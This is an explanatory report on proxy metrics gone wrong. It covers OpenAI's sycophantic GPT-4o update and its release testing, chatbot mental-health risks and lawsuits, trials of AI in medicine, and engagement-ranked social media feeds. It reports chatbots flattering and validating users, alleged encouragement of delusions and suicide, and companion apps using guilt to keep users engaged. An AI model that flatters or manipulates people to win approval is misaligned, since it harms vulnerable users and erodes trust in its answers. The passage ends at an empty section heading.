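Before a release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on others meant to test its personality. Its safety tests mainly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with everyone else's.

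Results from the prepared tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. These impressions were the only grounds for holding the update back. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

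The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in the reward. Like the imaginary lender with its faulty payment records, OpenAI was partly checking the model against its training signal, so flattering answers that pleased users counted as improvements.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

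OpenAI could very likely have caught the problem before release. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but no test in the release process measured it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites several sycophancy tests from 2023 and 2024, most of which checked whether a model would agree with false statements.

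Their own test is closer to what went wrong in April. It measures how often a model explicitly approves of what a user has done, as a share of the answers that take a clear position. They tried it on 11 models, which approved 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A developer could run the old and new versions of a chatbot on the same posts and compare the rates in an afternoon.

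The testers' vague unease about tone was a good reason to test for a few more days, but its importance is easy to overrate in hindsight. Almost any update could prompt similar unease, and a company that always delayed in response would release very little.

The problem also extended beyond one release. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that they tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update.

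### How many users show signs of distress

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Six months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often users' conversations contained signs of serious trouble. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, and the totals in the last column are based on that figure.

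| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap and don't add up to 2.96 million people. The total over a year would be larger than the weekly figure, because they won't all be the same people every week.

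OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot, and that a system sensitive enough to catch most real cases will also flag people who are fine. Suppose 300 in every million users show signs of psychosis. A detector that finds 240 of them and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of everyone else, or about 500 people, would flag about 740 people in total, or 0.07 per cent of users. Only a third of them would be real cases. On the other hand, no detector can find people who never mention their symptoms.

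Even perfect figures would show only how common these symptoms are among users, not whether ChatGPT caused them. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or suicidal in any given week even if ChatGPT had never existed. The share of users with symptoms would look much the same whether the chatbot made them worse, helped them or made no difference. To learn about cause, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot, or randomly give people different versions and follow what happens to them.

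The figures do show how many people a fault could reach. In an A/B test with 100,000 users, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If a new version responded badly to those 70 people and the rest liked it slightly more, its average rating would still go up.

### Experiments on sycophancy, loneliness and dependence

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. A random half talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was told to treat their actions as justified, and the rest talked to a version told to treat them as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9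 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. If real users react the same way, they will give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that make them less willing to apologise.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. The researchers say they left a neutral version out because participants often took neutral answers as approval. The study also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not what they later did.

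In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the US to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points. They did not spend less time with other people.

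Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20 and 0.19), which researchers usually call small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sycophancy had no effect. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

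The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. In Fang, Liu and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the season.

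The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, people who used a voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than people who typed, and on a dependence scale of 1 to 5 they scored 0.07 to 0.11 lower. Even these comparisons are a little unreliable, because the researchers adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, and using a voice led people to spend longer.

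It is also unclear whether chatting is especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the review also mentions an audit of six companion apps, five of which used tactics such as guilt to keep people from saying goodbye, and these tactics increased engagement.

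Small average effects are compatible with severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 seriously ill, a study of 1,364 people would most likely include no one who became ill, but 800 million users would include 80,000 such people. The experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the most serious accusations against ChatGPT.

### What the lawsuits allege

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family when he was struggling and became his "suicide coach".

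OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Neither point settles the case, because ChatGPT could also have given him harmful answers and made existing suicidal thoughts worse. But nobody can tell from the chat history what he would have done without ChatGPT.

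Another lawsuit concerns a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. It alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, told him his mother was spying on him, and was designed to flatter and validate users. OpenAI failed to stop the case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

These complaints concern much more than the April update. The Tech Justice Law Project says a complaint over another death accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o itself to market without meaningful safety testing and learning from what happened to the public.

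A San Francisco judge grouped 13 such cases together in early 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The number of cases depends on how many families find a lawyer as well as how many people were harmed, so it is a poor measure of the problem.

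In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states also sued OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and stay longer, and that it misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said it would keep working with experts and the states.

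### New tests and release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B test results are good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor ones. Under the new rules, ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, a side effect of a reward, still spread to later models.

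In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before releasing each new model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. The table compares an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Acceptable answers, GPT-5 before the update | Acceptable answers, after the update | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
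|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

An automated grader produced the first two columns of percentages. These percentages probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. If two equally good models each failed on a random tenth of conversations, a test made up only of the older model's failures would score the older model at zero and the newer one at about 90 per cent. For a similar reason, multiplying the 9 per cent of unacceptable answers about suicide by 1.2 million users would give too high a figure, because ordinary conversations are not as hard as the test.

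The clinicians' ratings are more convincing and show a smaller but still substantial gain, though clinicians judging the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers in real use had fallen by 65 to 80 per cent. That estimate relies on the company's own definitions of a good answer, which it also used to train the model.

Long conversations are harder to test because a request can look harmless without the messages before it. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In the company's internal tests of long conversations, its latest safety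 changes improved safe responses by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. When risks were spread over several conversations, the default model's gains were 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, and a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT needlessly wary of a user who is well. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked everyday answers with and without the summaries. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is again a measure of user approval.

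All these results are about what the model writes, so they make it plausible that fewer users in distress now get a harmful answer, but they don't show how those users fare afterwards. OpenAI could find out more by introducing a safeguard for a random half of consenting users first and asking both halves about their health and relationships over the following months.

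## People working with AI in medicine

OpenAI graded what ChatGPT wrote to people in distress, but a good answer helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. The same is true when someone asks a chatbot about a headache, or when a doctor works with AI software. Most tests of medical AI measure the model, which Suresh and Guttag call *f*, but what affects patients is the decision people reach with the model's help, which they call *h*. Researchers have measured *h* directly in several trials, and the results often differ sharply from what the model's scores suggest.

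### Members of the public and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites surveys that found one in six US adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. To find out whether this helps, the Oxford-led team ran a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults in autumn 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.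 Each of the four groups completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more than chatbot users | About the same as chatbot users |

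The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if one in three chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem because everyone picked one of the same five options. On that measure, GPT-4o alone still scored at least 20 percentage points higher than its users. For Llama 3, the difference could be due to chance.

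Information got lost at two points. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, although the models could name one in over 90 per cent of cases when given the whole scenario. When one did come up, people left it out of their final answer roughly half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39 per cent were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

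Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important symptoms, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

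### Why the usual tests missed this

Developers commonly test a model's medical knowledge with licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly reached the 60 per cent that a human needs to pass. But in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario.

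They also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, having a second language model play the patient and talk to the chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57 per cent of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their results also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

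The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing what to do, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. On naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. This is a reason for caution about the simulated conversations that OpenAI uses to test its mental health safeguards.

The study was also artificial, because its participants were healthy people playing a part for £2.25. Someone who is ill knows their own symptoms better than a person reading about them and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to think clearly. The results are therefore better evidence that exam scores and simulations can mislead than they are of how often real patients get the wrong advice.

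### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

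Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI after they have begun using it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

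| Period | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors come to rely on the software and become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI.

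If they are right, randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the trials compare examinations with and without AI, and using AI may make doctors worse at the unaided ones. In the Polish data, AI appears to add 3 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but nothing compared with the months before it was introduced.

### Was it loss of skill?

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that doctors with a heavier workload may have had less time or been more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, because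 the reason for the examination was unknown in 37 per cent of cases.

The figures for examinations with AI give this explanation some support. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish rate from 28 to about 34 per cent if nothing else had changed. The actual rate with AI was 25.3 per cent. Tired doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would lower the rate both with and without AI, but so might doctors who had stopped looking carefully. We therefore can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

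Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain why the centre with the highest rate (39.7 per cent) also had the largest fall (12.1 points). It is a weaker explanation for the overall decline, because the researchers had not chosen the centres for their high rates. Reassuringly, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

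A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the doctors' skill by the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

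| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent, and a measure that ignores small polyps could miss a decline in finding small adenomas.

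The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may therefore disappear once the software is gone. That seems plausible, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they could easily pay less attention on days without AI.

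Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Replying to letters about their paper, Budzyń and two colleagues called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

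### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

AI improved clinicians' work in Nairobi, at least as judged from their notes. Penda Health runs clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat almost every kind of illness. Its software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is advice the officer can open. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up warning before continuing, but always makes the final decision.

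Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinical officers, chosen at random. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The table shows the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error after the first month. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

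| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

Some of this improvement probably came from better notes. If an officer asked about a symptom but didn't write it down, a rater could count that as an error, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes. This matters most for the medical history and less for treatment, because the prescription is recorded either way. Raters often disagreed, but they did not know who had the tool, so their disagreements more likely obscured the difference than created it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

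### Interface and training

In an earlier version of AI Consult, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran automatically. Penda first considered having it check the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract, so the company moved the checks earlier. It also added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

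Even with these changes, officers ignored many warnings at first. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For comparison, the software also ran its checks silently for officers without the tool. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, told officers how they compared with others, and praised those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance, and they became clear only after the coaching began. Penda was also fixing technical problems that month, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

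The tool had a cost in time. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without.

### Better notes, similar outcomes for patients

Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after a visit, 3.8 per cent of those whose officer had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, and the difference may be due to chance. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who had been given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9 against 12.3 per cent).

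*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patient outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent of 4,654 in the control group.

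After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and 9 per cent of the control group's. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. The notes improved again, with better diagnoses and treatment plans.

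These results can be reconciled because most people who visit a clinic with a cough or fever recover whatever the officer prescribes. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one patient in 50 in the trial had a treatment failure. Even a real improvement in care would therefore barely show in patients' outcomes within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients.

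Individual patients may still have gained a lot. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that clinical officer Vyonne Njeri credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A trial that counts treatment failures within 14 days could easily miss such a benefit.

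### Would a newer model help?

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study used models from 2024, and both Nairobi studies used GPT-4o, so none of these results comes from a current model. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether the people using them will benefit.

The study's data suggest that a more knowledgeable model would not be enough. Working alone, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, yet people using either model did about as well as the control group. The models alone already named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time, so more medical knowledge could raise that rate by at most 5 points. A newer model could help more by asking about missing symptoms and saying clearly which possibility is urgent, but whether it does so has to be tested with people.

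The Nairobi trial supports this. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent of cases, partly followed it in 57 per cent and ignored it in 23 per cent. As with hospital sepsis alerts, correct advice has little effect if staff don't act on it. Unlike the earlier study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have limited the tool's effect. A stronger but slower model could be less useful. Penda valued speed over the deeper reasoning of slower models because advice had to arrive before the officer made a decision.

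### What shows up early and what takes months

Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks, using invented cases that put no patient at risk. A developer could run a similar study before releasing a medical chatbot, and it would reveal when people leave out symptoms or misunderstand the advice. Tests of AI Consult before its release also found a fault in which acknowledging one red warning could set off another.

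Other problems appeared only in working clinics. When many officers used AI Consult at once, its answers became too slow to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching officers at work, and rewrote the software so that answers took less than three seconds on average. The neglected warnings and the need for coaching also became apparent during the first month of use. A pilot of a few weeks can reveal such problems if someone measures what staff do with the advice.

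Changes in skill take longer to appear and are harder to measure. In Nairobi, the share of visits in which the software's first check produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the tool, while it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning. They may have been, but they also knew the software would check their notes, and may partly have learned to write notes that avoided warnings. The study did not test how well they worked after the tool was removed.

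A proper test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for many months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform unaided. Each group would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent, and more if doctors differ widely in skill.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. They argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to software may use the freed attention well, such as by inspecting hard-to-see parts of the bowel. Relying on the software in this way becomes unsafe if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when it fails. Practice with the software off would preserve those skills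 and show whether they were declining, although patients examined on those days would miss any benefit from the AI.

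## Ranking social media by engagement

Social media feeds are harder to study than medical AI. One clinician's software rarely affects another's patients, so a trial can compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't. But a change in how a platform ranks posts can change what people write, and those posts reach users whose own feeds still work as before.

A large platform has to rank posts because no user can read them all. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of X (formerly Twitter) write about 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements, but that goal is too broad to determine which post a particular user should see next. Platforms therefore predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, and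 use it as a proxy for what people value. Engagement is a less reliable proxy than the approval ratings OpenAI used in training ChatGPT, because someone who comments on a post may be objecting to it.

### Facebook's points system

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. Metz reported for CNN Business that the company drew up a plan that December to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018. Facebook said the goal was to encourage exchanges between friends and family. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points Facebook gave each kind of interaction.

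| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook also applied multipliers that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as whether they were friends.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than clicking "like", so the post must have made a stronger impression. "Angry" counted as much as "love", although Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has acknowledged that people can use reactions to show dislike.

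To illustrate the effect these points could have, suppose Facebook shows two posts to 100 people each. One is a friend's account of recovering from an operation, and the other insults people from a particular city.

| | Friend's recovery | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 30 | 6 |
| Emoji reactions | 4 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 6 |
| Reshares without text | 1 | 4 |
| People who say they want more posts like it | 70 | 35 |
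| Score if every interaction earns 1 point | 37 | 26 |
| Score with the 2018 points | 115 | 256 |
| Score with the 2018 points, but 0 for reactions | 95 | 206 |

The friend's post gets more interactions, and twice as many people want to see posts like it, but the insult scores more than twice as high under the 2018 points. Most of the insult's score comes from six comments, which could all be complaints. Even without points for reactions, the insult would still come first unless Facebook also cut the value of a comment from 30 points to less than 2.25.

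### What emerged afterwards

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying". The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that the post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled to find an audience. Peretti blamed Facebook's new ranking for both. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had a stake in the ranking, but it was also well placed to see which posts the new system rewarded.

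A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. Facebook staff had doubts too, and in May 2018 an employee gave a presentation on the question "Is Ranking Good?", one of many internal documents on the subject released by Gizmodo. These documents show what staff were discussing, but they are weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because outsiders have seen only parts of the company's analysis.

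Facebook later reduced the value of reactions. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* lists them at 0 to 2 points as of September 2020. In a news report carried by Canal Meio, Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the original launch, saying the company had tested several versions of the ranking beforehand and done significant research.

Facebook might have found part of the problem by showing the new ranking to a small group, asking them which posts they wanted to see, and checking whether those posts had moved down. But a small test couldn't have shown how publishers would respond, because they have little reason to write for a ranking that few people's feeds use.

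### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ran a check of this kind from outside the company. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed (a reverse-chronological feed). The users then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

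Compared with the most recent tweets, the tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Reading the tweets the algorithm selected also made people feel worse about the opposing party (0.17 standard deviations).

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18). Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted to see, except on politics, where it was a poor one.

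Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own party but about as much towards the opposing party. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make feeds more one-sided. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but a test with only about 20 tweets per person shows little about what a platform could do with millions.

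Replies may explain part of the mismatch between engagement and what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 US users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted tended slightly against them (−0.15). The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but those they replied to matched much less. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so users who argue with posts they dislike may be causing the algorithm to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues did not test this effect experimentally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

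### The 2020 election experiments

To study whether these feeds change people's politics, researchers usually measure affective polarisation, the extent to which people dislike the opposing party and favour their own. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers gave a random group of consenting users chronological feeds for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the amount of uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the amount from untrustworthy sources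 rose by over two-thirds. Their polarisation did not change significantly. Removing reshared posts from the feed made no detectable difference to polarisation either.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from their own side. For 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably, and they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

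A more drastic experiment had people deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts before the 2020 election. Deactivation reduced political participation, mostly online, and had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024, *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*).

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

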